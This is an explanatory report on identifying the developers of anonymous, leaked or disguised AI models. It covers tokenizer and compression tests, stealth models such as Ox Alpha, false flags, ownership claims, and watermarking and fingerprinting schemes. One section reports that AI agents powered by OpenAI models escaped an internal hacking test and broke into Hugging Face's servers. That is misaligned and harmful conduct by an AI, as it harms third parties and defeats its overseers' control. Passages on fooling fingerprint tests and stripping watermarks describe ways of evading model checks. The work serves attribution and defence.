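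The two tokenizer analyses probably disagreed so completely because Zhipu and Microsoft had both built on the same vocabulary. *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (Riley, 2026) mentions a reading of the token counts that pointed to cl100k_base, the vocabulary OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhipu included those tokens in GLM-4's vocabulary, and Microsoft used cl100k_base for Phi-4.

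In Davedean's February results for Pony Alpha, the GLM-4 and Llama 3 tokenizers, which both build on OpenAI's merges, gave the same token count for 11 of the 17 strings. Their counts differed on the other six, which were digits, Russian, Chinese and special markers. A test made up mostly of English and code could therefore match either company's tokenizer.

On 23 August, Riley reported results from modelprint, a tool by a developer known as unclecode. It sends nine probes to a service and compares the responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four token counts. No other laboratory's best candidate matched more than two token counts. Unclecode warned in the tool's documentation that such matches "prove shared infrastructure, not identity", because a company can run two different models on the same system.

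Shared infrastructure was still useful evidence in this case. According to Tabbit's summary, Ox Alpha's error messages were byte-for-byte identical to GLM-5.3's, including the numbered codes. Anyone can download a GLM tokenizer, but those messages came from the software on Z.ai's servers. Another developer might fine-tune a GLM model, but would be less likely to run it on those servers.

**The text itself.** DEJAN compared Ox Alpha's writing with that of known models using compression. A program such as gzip shortens a text by replacing repeated phrases with references to earlier ones. If two texts share many phrases, joining them before compression saves space. With C for the compressed size, the *normalized compression distance* is

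NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

If an unknown model's answers compress to 4,000 bytes, a known model's to 5,000, and the two together to 7,500, the distance is (7,500 − 4,000) / 5,000 = 0.70. If the two together compress to 8,800 instead, the distance is 0.96, and the texts have little in common. DEJAN's program compared Ox Alpha's answers with those of known models and found GLM's the closest. The method requires no training or access to the weights, but a model distilled from GLM might use many of the same phrases.

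DEJAN also got Ox Alpha to call itself GLM, made by Z.ai, although its hidden instructions told it to say that an undisclosed organization had developed it. This is better evidence than the usual self-description because the instructions, as DEJAN published them, did not mention GLM, so the name probably came from training. However, a model from another developer could also have picked up the name through distillation from GLM.

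On 25 August, Di Zhang wrote publicly that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Tabbit. No product with that name was on sale, so none of the tests could have produced it. The name probably came from someone with inside knowledge.

On 26 August, Z.ai confirmed that it had tested GLM-5.3-Flash under the code name Ox Alpha, entirely on Chinese-made chips, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026) noted that the free listing stopped working around the time of the announcement. This supports Z.ai's claim, because a false claimant would have had trouble arranging it.

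Z.ai also published the weights. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active for any one token. Anyone who had saved Ox Alpha's answers could now give the published model the same prompts and compare its answers.

Outside testers correctly identified Ox Alpha's developer and model family, but not the model itself. King of Computer Media had reported a widespread belief that it was GLM-5.3 with vision added, but the weights showed a different model. *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, describes a model less than half the size of GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, with a different attention design and ideas taken from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models. Testers could not have detected these differences from token counts.

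### Clues that carried less weight than they seemed to

Tbreak suggested that the advertised capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day narrowed the field of possible developers, which would make a giant like Microsoft more likely. But outsiders could not check the figure, and recorded use was far lower. Netcraft reports that use on OpenRouter peaked at more than 5 trillion tokens in a day, and Tabbit cites a report from OpenCode of 26 trillion in four days, an average of 6.5 trillion a day.

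Early test scores didn't help identify the developer either. Ox Alpha passed about 8 of 10 software tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and one Reddit thread insisted the model could not be Chinese. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 极客公园, gives the model's score on a larger set of tasks as about 63 percent. A model with a true success rate of 63 percent would pass at least 8 of 10 tasks about 22 percent of the time, so the early result could easily have been luck.

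An unreliable connection can also distort a test. 极客公园 reports that the researcher Serafim Batzoglou needed 551 requests to get 87 usable answers from Ox Alpha and couldn't tell whether the model or OpenRouter had caused the failures. An analyst comparing answers should count such failures separately rather than treat them as a trait of the model.

Netcraft found 80 new domains with "oxalpha" or "ox-alpha" in their names, registered in the six days before Z.ai came forward, and one was Google's top result for the model. Such sites passed questions on to the free service and could have added instructions or substituted another model, so tests run through them would have been very weak evidence of who made the anonymous model.

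### The other stealth models of 2026

OpenRouter had hosted several anonymous models earlier in the year. The table gives the leading or best-documented guess about each.

| Code name | Guess beforehand | Developer and model | Was the guess right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha (February) | GLM-5 | Z.ai, early GLM-5 | Yes |
| Hunter Alpha (March) | DeepSeek V4 | Xiaomi, early MiMo-V2-Pro | No |
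| Elephant Alpha (April) | – | Ant Group, Ling-2.6-flash | – |
| Ox Alpha (August) | A GLM model, most likely GLM-5.3 with vision | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | Developer and family only |

极客公园 names the developer of Elephant Alpha but reports no earlier guess, so this case doesn't count for or against the methods. With gpt2-chatbot included, outsiders identified the correct developer in three of four cases. Because there are so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from 19 to 99 percent.

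People guessed that Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha were GLM models because their token counts fit GLM better than its rivals. For Hunter Alpha, they relied on the matching knowledge cutoff and the expectation that DeepSeek had a new model coming. Expectations of a new release had also helped with Pony Alpha. Such expectations are a reasonable way to choose which models to test first, but they should not count again as evidence after the tests.

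Davedean had also thought OpenAI and Anthropic were unlikely to have made Pony Alpha because both had just released models. The same reasoning would have excluded Z.ai in August, because it had released GLM-5.3 only six days earlier. Past behaviour was little better as a guide, since Z.ai and Xiaomi had each tested a model anonymously before.

### Undisclosed reuse: Llama3-V and Composer 2

Outsiders have also found models whose developers had given their own names but left out whose work they had built on.

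In late May 2024, three student developers, two of them at Stanford, released Llama3-V. They said it could interpret images nearly as well as the best commercial models and had cost less than $500 to train. A GitHub user soon pointed out that its code and configuration had some names changed but were otherwise close to those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The weights also looked like MiniCPM's with a little random noise added.

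The MiniCPM team then tested Llama3-V on ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo strips. The team had trained its own model to read these characters, using images it had labelled itself and never published. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and it made many of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes on unpublished data are very hard to explain without copying, whereas correct answers alone might have come from another source. Two of the three Llama3-V developers apologised in early June, and their team withdrew the model.

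Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming a base model. Within about a day, a developer noticed that Cursor's service used an internal model name beginning with "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is a model from Moonshot AI with public weights, and "rl" normally stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of further training. A Moonshot employee added that the two models' tokenizers matched.

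Cursor then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Kimi, and one of its founders said it was a mistake not to mention this. The company said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model. Moonshot said the use was licensed. The best clue, like the download link in the LLaMA torrent, was a label that someone had forgotten to remove. An uploader could invent such a label, but Cursor had no reason to plant one that undercut its own announcement.

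### Why confirmed cases overstate the methods' reliability

Outsiders can check a guess only if someone later reveals who developed the model, and the developers who do so are not typical. Developers who test a model under a code name usually plan to announce it. Suppose the developers of 60 out of 100 anonymous models come forward. If outsiders were right about 54 of those 60 but only 16 of the other 40, their accuracy would be 90 percent on the confirmed models but 70 percent overall.

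Models whose developers stay silent are probably harder to identify. Z.ai already sold models that testers could compare with Ox Alpha, and it hid little except the name, leaving the tokenizer, video processing and error messages in place. A secret laboratory may have no public service to compare with, and leaked files don't come with a server whose error messages could identify the owner. Half of the evidence that identified Ox Alpha would not have existed for Miqu or for numbat, the alleged Anthropic leak.

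Hindsight also makes the guessing look better than it was. By 22 August, at least five companies were under discussion as Ox Alpha's developer, so someone was likely to be right. Had Microsoft announced the model, people would now cite Lukoszko's analysis as the success and dax's as a warning about shared tokenizers. A fair score would need to include every analyst's prediction, dated before the answer was known and with a stated confidence, as well as the cases that nobody has solved.

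## Forged evidence and deliberate misattribution

The developers of stealth models mostly just withhold their names. Someone who wants to mislead an analyst can also plant evidence that points to another party, which investigators call a *false flag*.

### Who gains from a false attribution

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) considers a thief who hides a stolen model's origin by reordering its hidden units or rescaling its weights. The thief could also add another company's name and chat template so that analysts suspect that company instead.

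A state may forge evidence to get another country blamed for its work, or simply to cause confusion. Talos, Cisco's security research group, warned in 2018 that a government could deny a cyberattack by citing outside analysts who had fallen for planted clues. A rival could damage a company by making the company's model look like a copy, or by passing off a harmful model as the company's. Hoaxers want attention, and a supposed leak from a leading laboratory gets more of it than a new fine-tune of Qwen.

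Criminals may pass off malware as a known developer's model to attract downloads. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Pluto Security linked the campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker because of comments in simplified Chinese, servers at Alibaba Cloud and the hours of activity. An attacker from anywhere could have arranged all three, and the company didn't identify the operator.

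### What each kind of evidence costs to forge

Evidence is worth more if it would be expensive to fake. The table lists types of evidence from the cheapest to fake to the most expensive, with rough cost estimates for a forger who starts from a capable public model.

| Evidence | What a forger needs | Rough cost | What may expose the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, metadata and chat template | A text editor | Minutes | Files that don't fit the label |
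| Stated developer and refusal style | Hidden instructions or a little fine-tuning | Minutes to hours | Questions in other languages, with no system message |
| Answers to a known fingerprint test | Fine-tuning on the imitated model's answers | Hours to days | New prompts and tests of ability |
| Knowledge and vocabulary | Training on dated text, or a new tokenizer and training to repair the damage | Days to weeks | Gaps on minor subjects, barely trained embeddings |
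| Weight match to a secret model | That model or a close relative | A theft or an insider's help | Records showing where the reference copy came from |

Names and descriptions take almost no effort to forge. The fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found had a copied description, and the codename "numbat" had been public for seven months before the alleged leak.

Models often name the wrong developer even when nobody is trying to deceive. In an example from *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), the Chinese model Spark answered that it was ChatGPT. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named another organization as their developer, most often OpenAI. A forged answer is therefore hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. Refusals are also easy to edit. In July, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed (Stokel-Walker,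 *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

Knowledge is harder to fake because an analyst can ask about any subject and any month, so the forger has to cover them all. Making a model look older than it is is harder still, since it has to stop using facts it has learned. A forger can avoid the work of giving a model a new vocabulary by starting from a public model that already has the right tokenizer.

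A forger can't deliberately match a secret model's weights without having seen them, and independent training almost never produces a close match by chance. An attacker may be able to recover the output layer, but not the layers before it, from a service that returns enough probabilities. Forgery-resistant signatures address this weakness. A match throughout the model therefore shows that whoever made the files had access to the secret model or a relative of it, though a thief could still have altered and relabelled the model.

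A forger can easily produce weights that match a public model by downloading that model and fine-tuning it. The resulting weights do descend from the public model, and only the claim about who did the later training is false.

*modelDNA* (2026) recommends combining unrelated kinds of evidence, so that a forger has to fake each one. Disagreement between them can also reveal tampering. Suppose two models look unrelated when an analyst compares their weights directly, but match on measurements that ignore the order of the hidden units. If a change in vocabulary size doesn't explain the discrepancy, someone probably reordered the units on purpose.

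### Imitating another model's answers

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied a company that sells access to a large model but secretly runs a smaller one. They fine-tuned small models to imitate larger ones on the kinds of prompts used in fingerprint tests, including LLMmap. The fine-tuning used knowledge of how each test worked, but not its exact prompts.

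| Small model posing as a larger one | Passed LLMmap before | Passed after | Real larger model passed | MMLU score, disguised | MMLU score, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as 7B | 12% | 95% | 92% | 38.1 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | 4% | 76% | 81% | 55.4 | 70.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini as Medium | 6% | 80% | 91% | 69.7 | 78.1 |

The disguised Gemma passed slightly more often than the real model, but the disguise didn't make the small models more capable. The disguised Gemma scored 8.7 on school mathematics problems, compared with 49.6 for the real one, so an ordinary benchmark would have exposed the disguise.

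Imitating a model from another family was harder on LLMmap, where the two impostors succeeded in 0 and 6 percent of attempts. A test based on writing style accepted the same two more than 95 percent of the time. A third test, which compares the distribution of many answers, was the hardest to fool. At worst, it accepted the disguised Phi-3 Mini 60 percent of the time, but it had already accepted the undisguised version 43 percent of the time.

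Zhang and colleagues also explain why narrow tests are vulnerable. An adapter of rank r can change a matrix in only r independent directions. Let R be the difference between the large model's matrix and the small model's, and C a matrix that represents what the test examines. After the best possible disguise, the largest remaining error is

σᵣ₊₁(CᵀR),

the (r + 1)th largest singular value of the product. If the test examines r directions or fewer, this is zero and the disguise is perfect. A test that examines more directions can still find a difference. The result covers one matrix rather than a whole model, and the largest model in the experiments had only 14 billion weights. It does suggest that an analyst should keep some prompts private and vary their subjects widely.

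### False ownership claims

An accuser can also rig the test without changing the models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, surveyed 16 schemes for proving that someone stole a model and attacked six of them. Four of the six use planted marks and two use fingerprints. All were built for image classifiers, not language models.

In most of these schemes, the owner keeps a set of images that its model labels in an unusual way, such as a picture of a cat labeled "truck". In a dispute, a judge runs the suspect model on the same images. An independent model should not make the same odd mistakes, so the judge treats the suspect as stolen if the share of matching labels exceeds a threshold.

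Separately trained classifiers share some mistakes, and a slight change to an image that fools one classifier often fools others. A dishonest accuser can choose test images that exploit these shared weaknesses. These images produce false matches with separately trained models that the accuser has never examined, including models trained later.

In one experiment, an independent model with a different design and different training data matched 94.3 percent of the accuser's images. For one fingerprint scheme, the threshold was 57.5 percent, midway between typical results for independent models and for copies. With thresholds set this way, false claims succeeded against all six schemes on all three image collections. They also succeeded against Amazon's Rekognition service, which matched about 68 percent of the images. The accuser doesn't need a good model, since one with 75 percent accuracy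 was enough to claim one with 86.3 percent accuracy.

Liu and colleagues say that the strictest thresholds stopped false claims against only one scheme, Li (b), whose threshold required a perfect match on two of the three collections. But their own figures show that a false claim also failed against another scheme, DAWN, where an innocent model scored 69.3 percent, below the threshold of 76.

Requiring accusers to publish a dated cryptographic commitment to their model and test images stops them from examining a victim's model and then inventing evidence to fit it. But the attack above succeeded despite such commitments, because the accuser can prepare the images before the victim's model exists.

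The test is safer if the judge generates it. With a fingerprint, the owner commits only to the model, and the judge creates the images if a dispute arises. Alternatively, the judge can train several models and run the accuser's images on them. If those models look stolen too, the images are not evidence of theft. For language models, *iSeal* (2025) similarly lets only the judge hold and send the test prompts.

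Training a model to resist such images helped less. It cut the match from 94.3 to 32.5 percent, which would still exceed one scheme's middle threshold of 29, and it lowered the model's accuracy by about 3 points.

Newer schemes have a related problem. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, attacked three that measure the distance between two models' outputs. They played a false accuser who tests models on unusually easy images, which any competent classifier labels with high confidence. On dog photographs, the distance to innocent models under a scheme called ModelDiff fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. The attack worked less well on another scheme, Zest, where innocent models remained further away than copies (0.114 against 0.095). The proposed defence is to fix a target pattern in advance and require the suspect model to reproduce it, which no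 independent model did in the paper's tests.

Weight comparisons are open to a similar fraud. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a "false lineage claim", in which an accuser presents a closely related model as the parent of the victim's. A rival could pass off a slightly altered copy of a company's public model as its own earlier work. The match would be genuine, but a dated commitment does help here, because the rival couldn't have made the copy before the company released the model.

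### Olympic Destroyer

One well-documented false flag involved ordinary malware. In February 2018, an attack disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It took down the Games' website, so people couldn't print their tickets, and cut off Wi-Fi for reporters at the opening ceremony. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reports that the malware also hit two resort hotels, the IT company Atos, and a company that supplies software to ski resorts.

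The Olympic Destroyer malware contained clues pointing to several groups. Talos noted that one file name resembled those used in an earlier bank attack by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. The routine for wiping large files also followed Lazarus's unusual method of overwriting only the first 4,096 bytes. Other code overlapped with tools used by the hacking groups APT3 and APT10, and some techniques resembled the NotPetya attack of 2017.

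None of this was strong evidence. The overlap with APT3 could have come from Mimikatz, a public password-stealing tool, and a published report had described Lazarus's file names and wiping routine. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (14 February 2018) suggested that the mixture might be a false flag.

A much stronger clue seemed to come from the *Rich header*, an undocumented list that Microsoft's build tools add to most Windows programs. It records the tools that produced the program and the number of components from each. According to SecurityWeek, the fingerprint found by the security company Kaspersky exactly matched known Lazarus components and appeared in no other file in Kaspersky's database.

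Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the file it was in and reported on Securelist, the company's research site, that the two didn't match. The header belonged to a program built with Visual Studio 6, but the code referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that version was current, and its startup routine was one that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, its header listed 58 C components and 14 C++ components, while the malware's header listed 11 and 3. No standard build could have produced that combination, so someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

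The researchers also found a version of the wiper with a header that appeared genuine. The header's timestamp was 10:42 on 9 February, less than two hours after the attack on the hotels, and this version no longer waited an hour before shutting computers down. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had built it in a hurry and forgotten to fake the header. A timestamp can be forged, but this version existed by 13:46 the same day, when someone uploaded it to a malware-scanning service.

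Kaspersky had noticed the match on 13 February but thought it seemed "too good to be true" and didn't blame Lazarus. Exposing the copied header made Lazarus a less likely culprit but didn't identify anyone else. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (March 2018) left the question open. It noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company previously seen with Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but anyone can buy those services.

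### Applying the same check to models

Training links a model's traits, so a forger who copies one may leave it inconsistent with the others. For example, a copied chat template may rely on control tokens whose embeddings show no sign of training. A supposed original checkpoint may show signs that someone expanded it from a 4-bit copy. Planted censorship may cover only famous topics, and only in one language.

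Some contradictions arise without forgery, because conversion replaces metadata and derivatives combine the work of several developers. Miqu, for example, had Mistral's chat format and weights descended from Llama 2, and both were genuine. The Rich header was decisive because no ordinary process could explain the mismatch, and an analyst should look for the same kind of mismatch in a model.

A clue that is easy to find, points to one party and confirms what people already suspect needs checking, but it may be genuine. The download link in the LLaMA torrent fit this description and was genuine.

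A leak can be real even if one clue is forged. A few obvious forgeries added to the files would help a developer deny a real leak. The analyst should discard the forged clue and judge the weights separately.

### Jokes that look like leaks

Some misleading uploads are jokes. The name of *AliesTaha/fable-traces*, posted on Hugging Face in July 2026, suggests a model trained on records of Anthropic's Claude Fable at work. Its description is serious, with installation instructions, a licence and the correct name of its base model, which is from Alibaba's Qwen family. The page showed 5,345 downloads in a month. A user called Abiray filed a spam report complaining that the model answered every question by saying that Egypt had beaten Australia.

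The page now states that the model is a joke, but according to a comment under the report, the uploader added this later. Copies of the repository made earlier would lack the warning, and a library that relied on names could list the model as a derivative of Fable. Asking the model two unrelated questions would be enough to expose the joke.

A serious upload can also become a false flag. The Hugging Face page for *Qwable-v1* openly describes a Qwen model trained first on outputs from Claude Opus and then on about 5,000 turns from one developer's week of Claude Code sessions. If someone reposted the weights without that page, the model's style of output could suggest Anthropic even though its weights matched Qwen. Before concluding that anyone meant to deceive, an analyst should read the repository's full history and the uploader's posts elsewhere from that time.

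## What a developer's confirmation or denial is worth

A developer usually knows whether a leaked model is its own, but it may have reasons to lie, boast or keep quiet. An analyst should ask what consequences the developer would face if its statement were false, and whether it would have said the same thing whether or not the model was its own.

### Mistral, Meta and silence

Mensch's account of Miqu is strong evidence because much of it was embarrassing or easy to check. He admitted that Mistral, a company known for its own models, had started one of them from Meta's Llama 2. Outsiders could check that claim, and Zhu and colleagues later confirmed it. The customer could have contradicted the rest of his account.

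Other parts of the post deserve less trust than the admission about Llama 2 because they served Mistral's interests. Mensch called the model old, mentioned good progress since and ended with "stay tuned!", which made the leak look harmless and advertised the next product. VentureBeat took this as a hint that Mistral had a model to match or beat GPT-4, and The Decoder also expected one.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the LLaMA leak in its statement to Vice. Denying a fake would have been easy, so the lack of a denial was mild evidence that the files were real. Meta's takedown notices were better evidence, though Meta asserted less in them than a reader might assume.

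A US takedown notice is a request for a website to remove material that infringes a copyright. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the sender must identify the work and the infringing material, state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and state that the notice is accurate. The only statement made under penalty of perjury is that the sender is authorized to act for the copyright owner. A sender can owe damages and legal fees for knowingly making a false claim of infringement, but not for an honest mistake.

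The notice that OpSec Online sent GitHub for Meta (2023) followed this pattern. The perjury clause covered OpSec's authority to act for Meta, not the claim that anyone was distributing LLaMA. The notice identified LLaMA by a link to Meta's announcement and gave the address of Presser's download tool. It included no file names or hashes, so it couldn't help anyone tell which of the circulating packages was genuine. It is still good evidence that Meta believed its model was circulating. A notice from a company that automatically reports anything with its product's name would be much weaker evidence.

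The uploader's response is also hard to interpret. To get the material restored, the uploader must state under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the site removed it through a mistake or misidentification, give a name and address, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. Few leakers would do that even if the notice were wrong. Removing the files also doesn't mean the site judged them genuine, since removal protects it from liability. A subpoena may be more useful for finding the leaker, because the copyright owner can request one from a federal court clerk to make the site identify the uploader.

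Silence is usually the weakest evidence. A company that never comments on leaks would say nothing about numbat whether it was genuine or fake. Silence means more if the company normally exposes fakes within a day.

### Denials and self-serving confirmations

An accused company has a reason to deny the accusation whether or not it is true. Huawei would probably have denied copying Qwen in either case, so its denial is weak evidence. Cursor's admission that Composer 2 started from Kimi is much stronger evidence, because a company that had trained its own base model would have had no reason to say otherwise.

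A denial deserves more weight if it is specific enough to check or if lying would be a crime, as in sworn testimony. The wording also matters, because a developer could truthfully say "This is not a model we have released" about any of its own unreleased checkpoints.

A company might falsely claim a strong anonymous model as its own to look further ahead than it is, although the real developer could object. Z.ai gained publicity by claiming Ox Alpha, but it also published the weights, so others could check the claim.

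### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company recovered a log of more than 17,000 events and used it to reconstruct the attack. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether the attacker had used a hosted model or one with public weights. The log recorded what the agents did, and Hugging Face had no weights to compare and no service to query.

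Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Both had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Outsiders had little chance of identifying the unreleased model without OpenAI's help.

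Some people dismissed OpenAI's admission that the models were its own as marketing. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, found the word "marketing" 81 times in one online discussion. Willison replied that Hugging Face would have had to take part in the deception. Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to the police before OpenAI came forward, which would have made a false confession risky. The admission is therefore very credible, though its description of the models' abilities as "state-of-the-art" is more self-serving.

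The first announcement also called the model "pre-release", which suggested that a product was coming. A week later, OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

A denial can be honest and still wrong. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and on 20 July connected it to the break-in. If a reporter had asked on 17 July, a spokesperson could have sincerely denied that OpenAI was involved. Before relying on a denial, an analyst should find out what the company checked.

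### Records that only the developer should have

A developer can support its statement with material that someone who only downloaded the leak would lack. Earlier checkpoints from the same training run are especially useful, because anyone can train leaked weights further, but it is much harder to work backwards to a convincing earlier checkpoint. An examiner can check that the weights move steadily towards the leaked ones and that the loss falls along the way. A genuine later checkpoint also helps show that the leak belongs to the same training run.

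If the leak is quantized, the developer can produce the full-precision weights and show that they round to the leaked values. An impostor could invent such weights by adding a little noise to the leaked ones, but only the real weights should predict text better than the leaked file does.

Training logs are easy to invent, so an examiner should load a few checkpoints and see whether they reproduce the losses in the log. A *trusted timestamp*, an independent service's signature on a file's hash and the time, can show that the logs and checkpoints existed before the leak, but not who made them.

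### Trigger-response marks

A developer can also prepare evidence by planting a mark in its model. For a trigger-response mark, the developer fine-tunes the model to give secret, unusual answers to particular prompts. If a suspect model gives many of these answers, it probably descends from the marked one.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, choose each answer as follows. They rank the possible next tokens, skip the likeliest ones that together make up 80 percent of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. The answer is uncommon but still sensible. An unrelated model can't know which of the three they picked, so its chance of giving that answer is at most one in three. With M prompts and k tokens to pick from, the probability that it gives at least m secret answers is at most

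exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²), if m is greater than M/k.

For 60 matches on 100 prompts with k = 3, that is about one in 1.5 million.

Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 such marks in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant loss of ability. A developer needs many because anyone who learns a trigger can block it, so each mark may work for only one public test.

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) uses a cryptographic hash to tie the answers to the questions, so that accusers can't pass off a model's existing quirks as planted marks. Suppose the hash of the whole set of questions picks each answer from a list of 256 words. An accuser who hadn't trained the model would have to try about a trillion (256⁵) sets to find one with five correct answers by luck.

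Someone could plant new marks in stolen weights and claim to be the owner. The real developer can answer that claim by producing an earlier copy without the new marks.

### Marked copies that can name the leaker

If every customer's copy has different marks, a leaked copy can also be traced to the customer who received it. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains the idea with films. A distributor hides a different code in each reviewer's copy and reads the code in any copy that leaks. Reviewers could try to defeat this by combining scenes from several copies, but a suitable set of codes still identifies at least one of the colluders, as long as their number doesn't exceed a chosen limit.

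Nasery and colleagues give each customer's copy a random selection of marks from a shared pool. Suppose customer A's copy has marks 1, 2 and 4, B's has 2, 3 and 5, and C's has 1, 5 and 6. A leaked model responds to marks 1 and 4, having lost mark 2 in later fine-tuning. Those responses match two of A's marks, one of C's and none of B's, so the leak probably came from A's copy. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, the method nearly always identified one of the three if each copy had about 500 marks. The number of marks needed rises steeply with the number of colluders.

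Training a separate mark into each customer's copy would be slow for a company with hundreds of customers. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that turns a written description of a mark into a small set of added weights in one step. They tested it on models with up to 7 billion weights.

A match between the marks in the leaked weights and those in a customer's copy identifies who received the copy but not necessarily who leaked it, as with the download link in the LLaMA torrent. The developer also knows every customer's marks and could use them to frame a customer. A customer accused this way should ask for dated proof of which marks its copy contained and a record of who else had access to that copy.

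Mensch said that the leaked copy, Miqu, was watermarked, but did not say what the watermark was or whether each customer had a different one. Mistral blamed a customer's employee within three days, which would fit a different watermark for each customer. But Mensch said that only "a few selected customers" had worked with the model, so Mistral may have found the employee by asking them.

### How well marks survive fine-tuning

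Results vary widely with the kind of mark. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) planted knowledge instead of fixed answers by training models on more than 300 stories about two invented families. They then gave a suspect model the first half of each story and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. The table gives the range of scores after fine-tuning on three public datasets.

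| Mark | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-SFT (fixed trigger and answer) | 0% | 12.5–87.5% | 0% |
| Chain & Hash | 0% | 0–10% | 0% |
| KinGuard (invented families) | 62–98% | 92–100% | 73–81% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The figures for IF-SFT and Chain & Hash are the share of triggers that still worked, so an unmarked model should score about zero. KinGuard's figure is the chance that a planted story scores higher than an unrelated text, so guessing gives 50 percent. An unmarked Llama 2 scored 55, so a KinGuard score of 62 is much weaker evidence than a 62 would be for the other two methods.

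The result for Chain & Hash also conflicts with its developers' finding that the marks survive heavy fine-tuning in most cases. Different training settings may explain the conflict. Nasery and colleagues found that 77 percent of their marks survived ordinary fine-tuning when they planted 1,024, and over 60 percent when they planted 8,192.

Newer designs spread the mark more widely. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* puts a statistical pattern into all of a model's answers to one kind of prompt, such as prompts in French. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes the owner's signature with an error-correcting code, so a few wrong answers don't destroy it. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) plants a preference for certain ways of organizing an answer. It detected this preference in all 57 combinations of model and alteration tested, with no false matches.

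That last mark also survived distillation. This is useful to an owner whose model has been imitated, but it means finding the mark in a leaked model doesn't prove the weights came from the owner. None of these results guarantees that a mark will survive attempts to remove it by a thief who knows the method. *iSeal* points out that someone with full access to the weights can remove a mark stored only there.

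### The secret order of the training data

A developer that planted nothing may still have a usual by-product of training: the random order in which the model saw its data. Models tend to remember recent examples slightly better than old ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned this into a test:

1. Take a random sample of n training examples and note when the original model saw each one.
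2. Measure the logarithm of the probability that the suspect model gives each example.
3. Subtract the same measurement for an unrelated reference model, since some texts are easier to predict than others.
4. Calculate ρ, Spearman's rank correlation between the results and the training order.

If the suspect is independent of the original training run, ρ should be close to zero, whatever data the suspect learned from. The p-value comes from comparing

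t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

with a standard statistical table, the t-distribution. Real correlations were tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the sample has to be large. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.16 with 10,000 examples but about 10⁻²³ with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In the three weakest Pythia cases, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict its original training text. Training order was still detectable in one OLMo model after a further 2.3 trillion tokens of training (p < 10⁻⁴), though the test needed 256 million tokens of text. The method also showed that a widely used Pythia model was probably trained on a different version of the dataset than its documentation states (p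 = 10⁻⁶⁰).

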